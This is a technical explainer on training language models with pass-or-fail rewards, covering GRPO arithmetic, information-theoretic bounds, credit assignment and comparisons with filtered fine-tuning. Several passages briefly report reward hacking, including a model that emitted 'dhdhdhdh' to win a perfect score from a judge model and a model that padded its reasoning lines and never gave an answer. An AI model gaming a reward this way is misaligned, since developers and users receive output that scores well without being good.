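# Pass-or-fail rewards and textual feedback as training signals for language models

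## How is a language model trained on pass-or-fail grades?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial. The system acts, something scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a language model is trained this way on a task with checkable answers, it writes a complete attempt, a program marks the attempt right or wrong, and the algorithm updates the model based on that one mark.

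OpenAI brought reinforcement learning to language models at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT, which learned from human judgments of its answers. Pass-or-fail grading became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and then with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a model that had only been pretrained, showed it no worked solutions, and rewarded it for correct final answers (plus a small formatting requirement). Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each step used 512 attempts, for a total of about 5.3 million.

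### Tokens, policy and rollout

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its vocabulary, the set of tokens it can use, typically holds between 32,000 and 150,000 tokens. The model takes a prompt and any text generated so far, and assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

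The theory of reinforcement learning developed around robots and game players, but its terms apply to language models with little change. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the language model as the policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. While the model is only writing text, all the randomness comes from the policy, unlike in a robot's environment, because appending a given token to the text always produces the same new text. Anyone can also return to the same prompt and sample again as often as they like.

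Rollout length varies with the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports around 500 tokens for grade-school arithmetic problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. When the model works as an agent, calling tools and reading their output over many turns, rollouts routinely reach 100,000 tokens or more.

### Where the grade comes from

The simplest grader compares a final answer with an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The model works out an answer and puts it in a box. A short script then extracts the boxed number, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77. The script ignores everything outside the box, so a rollout that reached 77 through two cancelling mistakes would also earn a 1.

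For code, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. For example, a function meant to return Fibonacci numbers passes if it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The whole rollout commonly gets a binary reward, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails, though some developers give partial credit.

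Many tasks, such as explaining opportunity cost clearly, have no answer key and can't be graded by a script. Instead, a person or another model compares two outputs and picks the better one, a choice called a preference label. Developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, on a large collection of these labels so that it can score new rollouts without a judge. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each output a score s and sets the probability that output A beats output B to 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring output an 88% chance.

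DeepSeek used both kinds of grader. For helpfulness, it trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer exposure led to reward hacking, in which the policy drifted toward outputs that scored well without being good. For the same reason, DeepSeek used no learned reward model for mathematics and code.

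### One training step

A policy-gradient step begins with sampling: the policy produces some rollouts, and the grader scores them. The algorithm then converts each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better the rollout did than expected, and changes the model's weights in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the rollout, π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to that whole rollout, and A is the advantage. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Together, these numbers give the direction to move the weights to make the rollout more likely. The step goes in that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction, making the rollout less likely, if A is negative.

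The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

One training step therefore adjusts the probability of every token in the rollout. When the whole attempt has a single advantage, that advantage multiplies the adjustment for every token.

The grader enters the formula only as a number, so training doesn't require differentiating the grader. A unit test's verdict has no meaningful derivative with respect to a token. The policy's expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) × R(y) over all possible rollouts y, where R is the reward. Since ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, the gradient of that sum is the average of R × ∇ log π over rollouts drawn from the policy. Averaging R × ∇ log π over a sample of those rollouts therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

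That derivation uses the raw reward R in place of the advantage A. Raw rewards work in principle, but the gradient estimate is noisy. With grades of 1 and 0, failures would contribute nothing, and a success on a trivial problem would get the same weight as a success on a very hard one. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt. Lambert shows that any baseline that does not depend on the rollout leaves the average update unchanged (probabilities always sum to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero) and can reduce the noise substantially.

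Methods differ mostly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text, and this network is typically about as large as the policy. DeepSeek did away with it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The idea is to sample several rollouts for the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. In its plainest form the advantage is

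advantage of a rollout = its reward − mean reward of its group

GRPO and similar methods have since become the default for language models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to two advantages: the methods save memory, and a language model can easily make many attempts at the same prompt, which is harder to arrange with most robots.

### A worked example

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses groups of eight rollouts per problem, while DeepSeek used 64 in its 2024 work and 16 for R1. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the group mean is 2/8 = 0.25, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The advantages sum to zero because the two upward pushes of 0.75 balance the six downward pushes of 0.25.

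Every token in a rollout gets the rollout's number. If a correct attempt runs to 3,000 tokens, all 3,000 get +0.75, including any detour that the model later abandoned. If a wrong attempt is sound for 4,000 tokens and then drops a minus sign, those 4,000 tokens get the same −0.25 as the error.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to other outcomes. Its last column follows the original version of GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

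| Correct out of 8 | Group mean | Advantage if correct / if wrong | After dividing by standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none / 0 | no update |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 / none | no update |

When all eight rollouts get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem, no matter how many tokens the rollouts contain.

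Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against it because it gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Lambert points out that a problem with one success in eight may be exactly the one worth learning from, and that it gets less weight without the division. The 2025 paper also objects to the way GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then receives a tenth of the push per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens does, which may be part of the reason DeepSeek's model wrote longer and longer responses as training went on. The discussion from here on assumes the plain difference, reward minus group mean.

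### Credit assignment

The dropped minus sign is an example of the credit assignment problem, which is working out which parts of a rollout caused its success or failure. GRPO does not address this problem within a rollout. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works on shorter rollouts, but expects it to become less and less informative as rollouts get longer. If an agent makes one bad tool call at its third turn and then dozens of good ones, a failing grade penalises them all equally.

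In theory, PPO does better because its second network gives each token a separate advantage. But that network learns to predict values from the same end-of-rollout grades, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that this may make it hard to get accurate values for every token. Another option is to grade each step of the reasoning, which requires a person or model to judge the steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists token-level credit assignment as an open research problem.

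### On-policy and off-policy training

Training is on-policy when the model learns from its own current outputs, and off-policy when the outputs come from any other source. The eight rollouts above are on-policy data. Eight solutions copied from a textbook, written by a stronger model, or produced by the same model a month earlier in training would be off-policy.

In practice, the distinction between on-policy and off-policy training is not sharp. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers tend to take several update steps per batch. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 portions, one per update, so the policy had already changed 15 times before it trained on the last portion. Most writers still call this on-policy training. The standard correction for the outdated samples multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of its current probability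 to its probability at sampling. A token whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.24 gets a ratio of 1.2. PPO and GRPO also limit how far the ratio can drive an update, which keeps stale data from changing the policy too much in one batch.

### Bits, entropy and KL divergence

The information in a grade and in a page of criticism can be compared by measuring both in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Entropy is the average information in an outcome. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because most tosses are easy to guess. A binary reward carries at most one bit on average.

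KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum over all outcomes of p × log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two are identical. If the policy gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each as the next token, and another model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the policy from the other model is 0.74 bits. The order matters, since the divergence in the opposite direction is 0.53 bits. To keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point, developers often subtract a small multiple of the KL divergence between the two from the training objective. Many recent recipes for reasoning tasks leave this penalty out.

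### Three kinds of signal

When a program crashes during testing, its binary reward is 0, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage equally to every token. A teacher, meaning a second and usually stronger model, could instead supply its own next-token probabilities at every position in the program, giving the policy a target wherever the two models differ. The error message is a third possible signal, but ordinary pass-or-fail training discards it and uses only the 0. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the message reports a division by zero at line 73 and lists the input that caused it.

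*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) describes a range of training signals, with the single bit per rollout at one extreme and distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher, at the other. Distillation gives dense guidance, but it needs demonstrations or a better model, and the developers of the most capable models have no better model to use. Written feedback falls between the two. It gives the policy more information than a grade and takes less work to produce than a full demonstration, and compilers, test suites and dissatisfied users already produce a lot of it. Much of this feedback, though, is available only during training. Users want a good first answer and can't critique it before they see it, so the model has to learn from feedback in training and then answer well without it.

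## How much information does one graded attempt carry?

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, however long the rollout. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Training on ordinary text, by contrast, gives the model the correct next token at every position.

In autumn 2025, several people argued from this comparison that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train language models. In September, John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, put the argument in mathematical form in *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines about training small add-on sets of weights. In October, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied it to long tasks in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Eight days later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likened learning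 from a final grade to "sucking supervision through a straw" in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). The host, Dwarkesh Patel, followed with an essay on the podcast's website late that year. In July 2026, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) restated the argument for rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Schulman's bound

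Let R be the grading rule that determines which outputs pass, and suppose the training algorithm starts without access to it. The mutual information I(G; R) is the average number of bits by which knowing an update G reduces uncertainty about R.

The update from one rollout is

G = S × Adv

Here Adv is the advantage and S is the gradient ∇ log π(y | x). We hold the history fixed, meaning the current policy and all training so far. The policy samples its rollout without access to the grader, so S depends on the policy and on chance, but not on R. Any information about R must therefore come through Adv.

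The next step uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that calculation cannot add information. Anyone who has S and Adv can multiply them to get G, so G cannot reveal more about R than the pair does:

I(G; R) ≤ I((S, Adv); R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv)

The equality holds because S alone carries no information about R, so all that remains is the information Adv adds once S is known. The last inequality holds because a variable can't carry more information than its own entropy, H. If the advantage can take B distinguishable values, its entropy is at most log₂ B. With a binary reward and a baseline fixed in advance, the advantage can take only two values, so the limit is one bit.

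A pass-or-fail grade adds at most one bit of information to an update, even if the update changes billions of weights. Once the rollout exists, a computer could work out both possible updates before the grader runs, one for a pass and one for a fail, so the grade only selects between them.

In GRPO, a single advantage can take more than two values because its baseline depends on the other rollouts in the group. Eight grades still determine all eight advantages, so a group of eight carries at most eight bits, and often fewer. If a problem has one right answer and the eight rollouts reach only three different answers, either one of the three is right or none is. Those four possibilities carry at most two bits.

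Schulman makes the claim only about policy-gradient methods. Model-based reinforcement learning, which also trains a system to predict what it will observe, could extract much more information from each attempt. Ord notes that replacing pass or fail with a 32-bit number would raise the limit to 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

The proof also assumes that S is independent of R, which is true when the policy only writes text. If an agent runs the unit tests halfway through a rollout, their output is in its context from then on. S then depends partly on the grader, and the one-bit limit no longer follows from this proof.

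### How the pass rate changes the count

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and most grades carry less. A policy that never passes gets the same grade every time, so the entropy of its advantage is zero and it learns nothing. The table shows the cases in between. An outcome of probability q carries −log₂ q bits when it occurs, and the entropy is the average of this quantity over passes and fails.

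| Pass rate | Bits in a pass | Bits in a fail | Average bits per grade | Rollouts per bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |

A pass on a very hard problem is highly informative but rare, and each failure carries almost no information, so the average attempt carries little. The same is true of very easy problems, where failure is the rare and informative result. Ord points out that many practical uses need success rates above 99%, and a model approaching that level gets little information from each further attempt.

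Patel uses the same calculation to explain why reinforcement learning researchers often arrange problems in order of difficulty, and why they have had great success with self-play. Ordering the problems keeps the pass rate in the middle range as the policy improves. In self-play, a game-playing program competes against a copy of itself. This evenly matched opponent keeps the win rate near 50%, where each result carries the most information.

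### Bits in a whole training run

In one of Schulman's experiments, a model was trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. The 320,000 grades carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.1, the limit would be about 150,000 bits.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without worked solutions, using 5.3 million rollouts. Each pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, so the grades carried at most 5.3 million bits in total, less than a megabyte. Thinking Machines puts a language model's usual loss on its training text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it, at about one bit per token. By that measure, R1-Zero's grades carried no more information than 5.3 million tokens of ordinary text, or a few dozen novels, while pretraining uses tens of trillions of tokens.

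A pass-or-fail grade supplies less information per token as tasks get longer. Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Agents use far more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million input and output tokens per task. With that allowance, o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such an attempt involves around a million output tokens. A binary grade would then supply less than a millionth of a bit per token, even at the most informative pass rate.

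### Comparing a grade with the answer

Patel separates two reasons for the inefficiency:

bits per unit of compute = samples per unit of compute × bits per sample

Long rollouts reduce the first factor, because each sample takes more compute to generate. Patel's essay is mainly about the second. It compares learning from grades with supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answer, called the label.

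If a question has 16 equally likely answers, a label that gives the correct one carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the model instead guesses and gets a pass-or-fail grade, it passes with probability 1/16, and the grade carries only 0.34 bits on average. The average is low because most guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess rules out only one answer.

The gap between a label and a grade widens as the number of possible answers grows. Patel gives the example of an untrained model completing "The sky is". A label supplies "blue" immediately. With only grades, the model would have to guess from a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. The label carries 16.6 bits, and each grade carries about 0.00018 bits. The model would need roughly 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right word.

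A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested this on the toy task of memorising a number between 1 and N. The theory predicts that learning from labels takes about the same number of attempts for any N, while learning from right-or-wrong grades takes a number proportional to N. The post reports that the results of 60 small training runs fit this prediction.

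Patel's general formulas are −log₂ p bits for the label and the entropy H(p) for the grade, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. They work for the 16-answer question, but at p = 0.9 they give 0.15 bits for the label and 0.47 for the grade. The grade cannot carry more information than the label, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out the grade.

Readers found and explained the mistake in comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. The first formula gives the information in only one case, where the correct answer is the one that had probability p. The second gives an average over passing and failing. A fair comparison averages both, but averaging the label's information requires the probability of every other possible answer, which Patel's formulas leave out.

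With only two possible answers, the label and the grade are equivalent, because a failing grade shows that the other answer is correct. If the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each signal carries 0.47 bits on average. If 15 alternatives share the remaining 0.1 equally, the label carries 0.86 bits, while a grade on the most likely answer still carries 0.47. For three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one commenter calculated that the label averages 1.49 bits and a grade on a guess drawn from those probabilities averages 0.91.

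The objection is correct, and fixing the error makes grades look less informative. A grade can carry as much information as a label, but never more. Patel's conclusion still holds at low pass rates, where the argument for it is strongest.

The chart in Patel's essay is poor evidence about how much of training happens at low pass rates. Patel plots pass rate on a logarithmic scale, reasoning that each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of compute. On that scale, grades are informative only in a short stretch at the very end of training. Commenters replied that the known scaling laws describe loss or error rate, and that a logarithmic scale for errors would instead stretch out the range between 90% and 100%. Grades also become uninformative as the pass rate approaches 100%. Still, a policy starts with a low pass rate on any problem that is hard for it.

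For long answers, counting tokens exaggerates the advantage of supervised learning over grades. Schulman suggests that supervised learning provides information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less per token. But many different programs can pass the same tests, and much of the text in any one of them reflects arbitrary choices such as variable names. If the policy passes once in 1,000 attempts, seeing a passing program narrows the possibilities about a thousandfold. This provides about 10 bits of information about how to pass the tests, even if the program is 5,000 tokens long.

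### Ceilings and actual learning

Ord estimates that each token in pretraining gives an untrained model at most about 16 bits of information, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 or 100,000. His estimate falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 bits once it is well into training and can also use the context. Thinking Machines gives a lower figure of about one bit.

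These are all upper limits. Patel gives the example of a text that begins "Bob's favorite color is". The next word will always be somewhat surprising, because it depends on Bob, but seeing it teaches the model almost nothing about other texts. Similarly, Thinking Machines points out that the total loss during a first pass through a dataset measures how many bits it would take to memorise the dataset, which is more than a model needs to learn to predict new text better.

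Ord checks the 3-bit estimate against GPT-4, assuming about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training data. At around 30 bits of storage per parameter, GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage per training token, which matches the estimate. But a parameter's storage space is a poor measure of how much information it holds. Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have retained only about 0.2 bits per training token, one-fifteenth of Ord's estimate.

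Even this much more cautious estimate of what pretraining teaches is 2,000 times the most that a binary grade can supply per token of a 10,000-token rollout. For a million-token rollout, the ratio is 200,000.

Ord and Patel both concede that how much the gap matters depends on what the bits are about. A grade on a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while a lot of text on the internet is of little use. Patel adds that pretraining data may contain instructions for a job but rarely contains the thinking behind it, including how to notice and correct a mistake. A model can practise that thinking in its own rollouts. But he argues that these valuable bits are available only when the pass rate is reasonably high.

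Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning succeeds anyway because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became far better than people at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made learning another harder. Ord expected language models to follow this pattern, with strong gains on the skills that developers target and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. Counting bits cannot settle this hypothesis about generalisation, because a few bits could be enough to select a habit that is useful almost everywhere.

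In a follow-up, *How well does RL scale*, Ord attributes most of the first reasoning models' improvement over base models to their longer reasoning at the time of use. Reinforcement learning added a smaller but notable gain at the same reasoning length. But this split probably understates the effect of training, because reinforcement learning also taught the models to use longer reasoning.

### Groups with identical grades

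GRPO does not even use all the information that its grades contain, since a group with identical grades produces no update. If each of N rollouts passes independently with probability p, the chance of this is

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

Song and colleagues derive this formula for second attempts that a model makes after reading feedback, but it holds for any group of binary grades. With a pass rate of 0.01 and 16 rollouts, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.85, so about 85% of groups produce no update. If each rollout has 10,000 tokens, each of those groups uses 160,000 tokens that don't contribute to training.

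| Pass rate | No update, 8 rollouts | No update, 16 rollouts | No update, 64 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The figures are the same for easy problems, so a pass rate of 0.99 also wastes 85% of groups of 16.

At a pass rate of 0.01, sixteen failures in a row carry about 0.23 bits of information in total. An algorithm with a separately learned baseline, such as PPO, could still make a small update against those rollouts, but GRPO discards the information by subtracting the group's own mean reward. Larger groups help, but at this pass rate it would take about 300 rollouts per problem to bring the share of groups in which every rollout fails below 5%.

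### Noisy updates

Even when a group contains a pass, the resulting update may be a poor estimate of the right direction. Song and colleagues calculate that the number of rollouts needed to estimate a single component of the gradient, such as the direction in which to move one weight, is at least on the order of 1 divided by the pass rate.

As a simplified case, suppose the pass rate is 0.01 and, with raw rewards, each passing rollout pushes a certain weight by +1 and each failing rollout pushes it by 0. The average push, which is the signal, is then 0.01. The typical size of a push, measured by its root mean square, is √0.01 = 0.1, so the noise in one rollout is about ten times the signal. Averaging over N rollouts reduces the noise by a factor of √N, so it takes about 100 rollouts for the noise to shrink to the size of the signal.

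The signal-to-noise ratio of one rollout is at most the square root of the pass rate. It is lower if passing rollouts push the weight in different directions, and the estimate then needs more rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.001, the estimate needs at least about 1,000 rollouts, or 10 million tokens if each rollout has 10,000. The same rollouts can be used for every weight, so the number needed does not multiply with the size of the model.

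The proof assumes that training uses raw rewards, without subtracting their average, and that the policy stays close to its starting point. The first assumption makes little difference on hard problems, where the average reward is near zero. The second restricts the result to early training. When the pass rate rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the minimum number of rollouts falls from about 1,000 to about 10.

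This noise is easy to confuse with the shortage of information. An early version of Patel's essay counted the rarity of correct samples as a loss of information on top of the low entropy of the grades. A commenter pointed out that the entropy formula already accounts for that rarity. Patel agreed and rewrote the passage to discuss variance instead. A batch with no passes provides almost no training signal, while a batch with one produces a sudden large update.

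Averaging over more rollouts makes each update less noisy, but each grade still carries the same fraction of a bit. Late pretraining is noisy even though each token carries plenty of bits, because so many of those bits concern unpredictable details like Bob's favourite colour.

### Which tokens were at fault?

Karpathy's complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast was mostly about credit assignment. Training reinforces the wrong turns in a successful rollout along with everything else, while a person would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

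Identifying which token made an answer fail is a separate problem from the grade carrying little information. If an answer is one token long, any error must be in that token, but the grade still carries at most one bit.

Karpathy's description is accurate for a single rollout, but over many rollouts the errors tend to cancel. Suppose half of all rollouts include an unhelpful detour, and 20% of those pass, compared with 40% of the rest. The overall pass rate is 30%. A rollout that takes the detour and passes anyway gets an advantage of +0.7, so training reinforces the detour in that case. But the average advantage is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for rollouts with the detour and +0.1 for those without it. Given enough samples, training makes the detour less likely.

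Measuring the detour's effect reliably takes many samples. Among 16 rollouts that contain the detour, the random error in their average advantage is about 0.1, as large as the effect itself. A long rollout contains many such choices, most with much smaller effects on the outcome, and they all share one grade. The lack of credit assignment therefore adds noise, which is why Karpathy called the method noisy.

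Grading each step would address this, and Patel asked why it had not become standard. Karpathy answered that checking a final answer takes a simple comparison, but there is no obvious way to score a partial solution automatically. Developers try using language models as judges, but training against a judge for long enough leads to reward hacking. Karpathy described a run in which the reward jumped to a perfect score. The model's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge had never seen in training and rated as certainly correct. Karpathy said that adding the string to the judge's training data as a wrong answer would fix that case, but the new judge would have other weaknesses.

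## Why does reinforcement learning work so well if the signal is so thin?

Reinforcement learning can improve a language model a great deal within tens to thousands of updates. In a small example from *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics for 100 updates of 16 rollouts each. The model's accuracy on 100 held-out problems rose from about 37.5% to 52%. The 1,600 grades carried at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about the size of a couple of typed sentences.

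Longer runs often make most of their gains early. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a 500-update run with a 50-update run at five times the learning rate. The short run averaged 55.6 on the main benchmarks, 1.4 points behind the long one. The model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the tokens of worked examples, so a weaker model might need a longer run.

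### Relevant and irrelevant bits

Beren Millidge, whose July 2026 essay extended the bit count to rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, suggests that reinforcement learning works mainly because a grade is more relevant to its task than most text is, a point Ord and Patel had conceded. Millidge labels this explanation speculative. All of the information in a grade concerns success at the task, while most of what the model learns from ordinary text is noise for that task.

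*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) had proposed a similar hypothesis in February. Under this hypothesis, averaging over many graded rollouts separates the features that help from those that don't. A worked example has no grade, and nothing in it marks which features matter, so the model has to learn all of them.

A few bits can improve a model's performance a lot when they concern a habit that affects every problem. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right but boxes them only half the time. If the grading script rejects unboxed answers, the model's pass rate is 30%. Boxed answers pass 60% of the time and unboxed ones never do, so a few dozen grades are enough to show that boxing helps. Once the model always boxes its answers, its pass rate doubles, even on problems that were not in the training set.

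Gernitis's project offers some evidence that a training signal's relevance can matter more than its quantity. It used the same algorithm with three different rewards. Pass-or-fail grades produced the rise to 52%. Scoring every token by the probability a larger model assigned to it brought accuracy to only 43%. With a score for each line of reasoning, accuracy peaked at 48% and then fell to zero, because the model learned to keep adding lines and never give an answer. The token-level reward was at a disadvantage, though, because the larger model's solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens and Gernitis cut rollouts off at 1,536.

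Millidge goes too far in calling the single bit all signal. The grade is relevant, but without credit assignment it is also noisy.

### The model must already succeed sometimes

Millidge's explanation holds only if the pretrained model already solves the task some of the time, a condition Patel had also stressed. Reinforcement learning can then make the small change that turns occasional success into regular success. It could not teach a model English from scratch, because that would take far too many bits.

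The size of this change can be calculated for a single problem. Let p be the pass rate, and imagine a new policy that produces only the old policy's passing rollouts, in the same proportions as before. It always passes, and it gives each passing rollout 1/p times its old probability. Its KL divergence from the old policy is therefore

log₂(1/p)

| Pass rate | Bits of change needed | Average rollouts to get one pass |
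| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 1 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 | 1 trillion |

If a model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, it needs only about 40 bits of information to solve it reliably, but a training run would never find those bits by sampling. A worked solution or a good hint could supply them immediately.

Pretraining provides the starting pass rate. When ordinary text has too few examples of a behaviour, such as using tools over many turns, developers add a stage called mid-training, which is next-token training on text closer to the target tasks. Millidge uses the same reasoning to explain why earlier game-playing agents needed so much practice. They began with random weights, so they had to learn everything about the game from rewards.

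The pass rates in Gernitis's project are consistent with this explanation. Before training, the model solved 30% of a 500-problem test set with one sampled attempt per problem and 54% with four. Training brought its single-attempt accuracy close to the original four-attempt rate, although the two measurements used somewhat different test conditions. The starting pass rate is not a permanent limit, however, because habits learned on easier problems can raise the pass rate on harder ones until those start to produce useful grades too.

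### Training on successful rollouts

Millidge also makes a comparison that seems to rule out the amount of information in the signal as the explanation. A developer can sample rollouts, discard the failures and fine-tune the model on the successes. This method computes a loss on every token, so on a simple bits-per-token view it should easily beat policy gradients. Millidge says it does worse, and concludes that the difference must lie in the objective.

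But this kind of fine-tuning gets no more information about the task than reinforcement learning does, because the model wrote all of the tokens itself. If it trained on its own unfiltered rollouts, the average update would be zero, since ∇ log π averages to zero over samples from the policy. The only new information comes from the pass-or-fail grades used to filter the rollouts.

The objective is also the same. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, the policy gradient from N rollouts is

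(1/N) Σ R × ∇ log π(y | x)

Failures have a reward R of 0, so they add nothing to the gradient, which reduces to the sum of ∇ log π over the successes. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the gradient for fine-tuning on those successes. *DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on filtered samples and GRPO as one gradient with different coefficients. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) fits several earlier self-training methods, including STaR and ReST, into the same framework. The equivalence with fine-tuning is exact only for fresh rollouts, because a stored set of successes becomes off-policy as the model keeps training on it.

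GRPO subtracts a baseline, the group's mean reward, from each reward. With two passes in a group of eight, each pass gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, where filtered fine-tuning uses weights of 1 and 0. Averaged over many groups, the plain GRPO update points in the same direction as the filtered fine-tuning update and is one-eighth smaller. Any large difference in results must therefore come from noise, from reusing old rollouts, or from how the methods weight different problems.

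In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how large the difference is. They trained two models on mathematics problems, with four rollouts per problem, and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks. RAFT repeatedly samples rollouts and fine-tunes on the successes. RAFT++ adds the probability ratios and limits that PPO uses to handle stale rollouts.

| Method | Learns from failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
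| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Policy gradient, rewards of +1 and −1 | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster for the first 100 to 200 iterations, and then GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute RAFT++ falling behind to a rapid drop in its policy's entropy, meaning that the policy settled on a narrow range of solutions and stopped exploring. One likely cause is that RAFT keeps reinforcing whichever solutions it samples, even on problems where every rollout passes, whereas GRPO makes no update on those problems.

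Xiong and colleagues also found that the policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 did worse when training included problems where every rollout failed. Most of GRPO's advantage over this method came from skipping those problems. The failures carry a little information, but making four wrong answers less likely doesn't indicate what the model should write instead.

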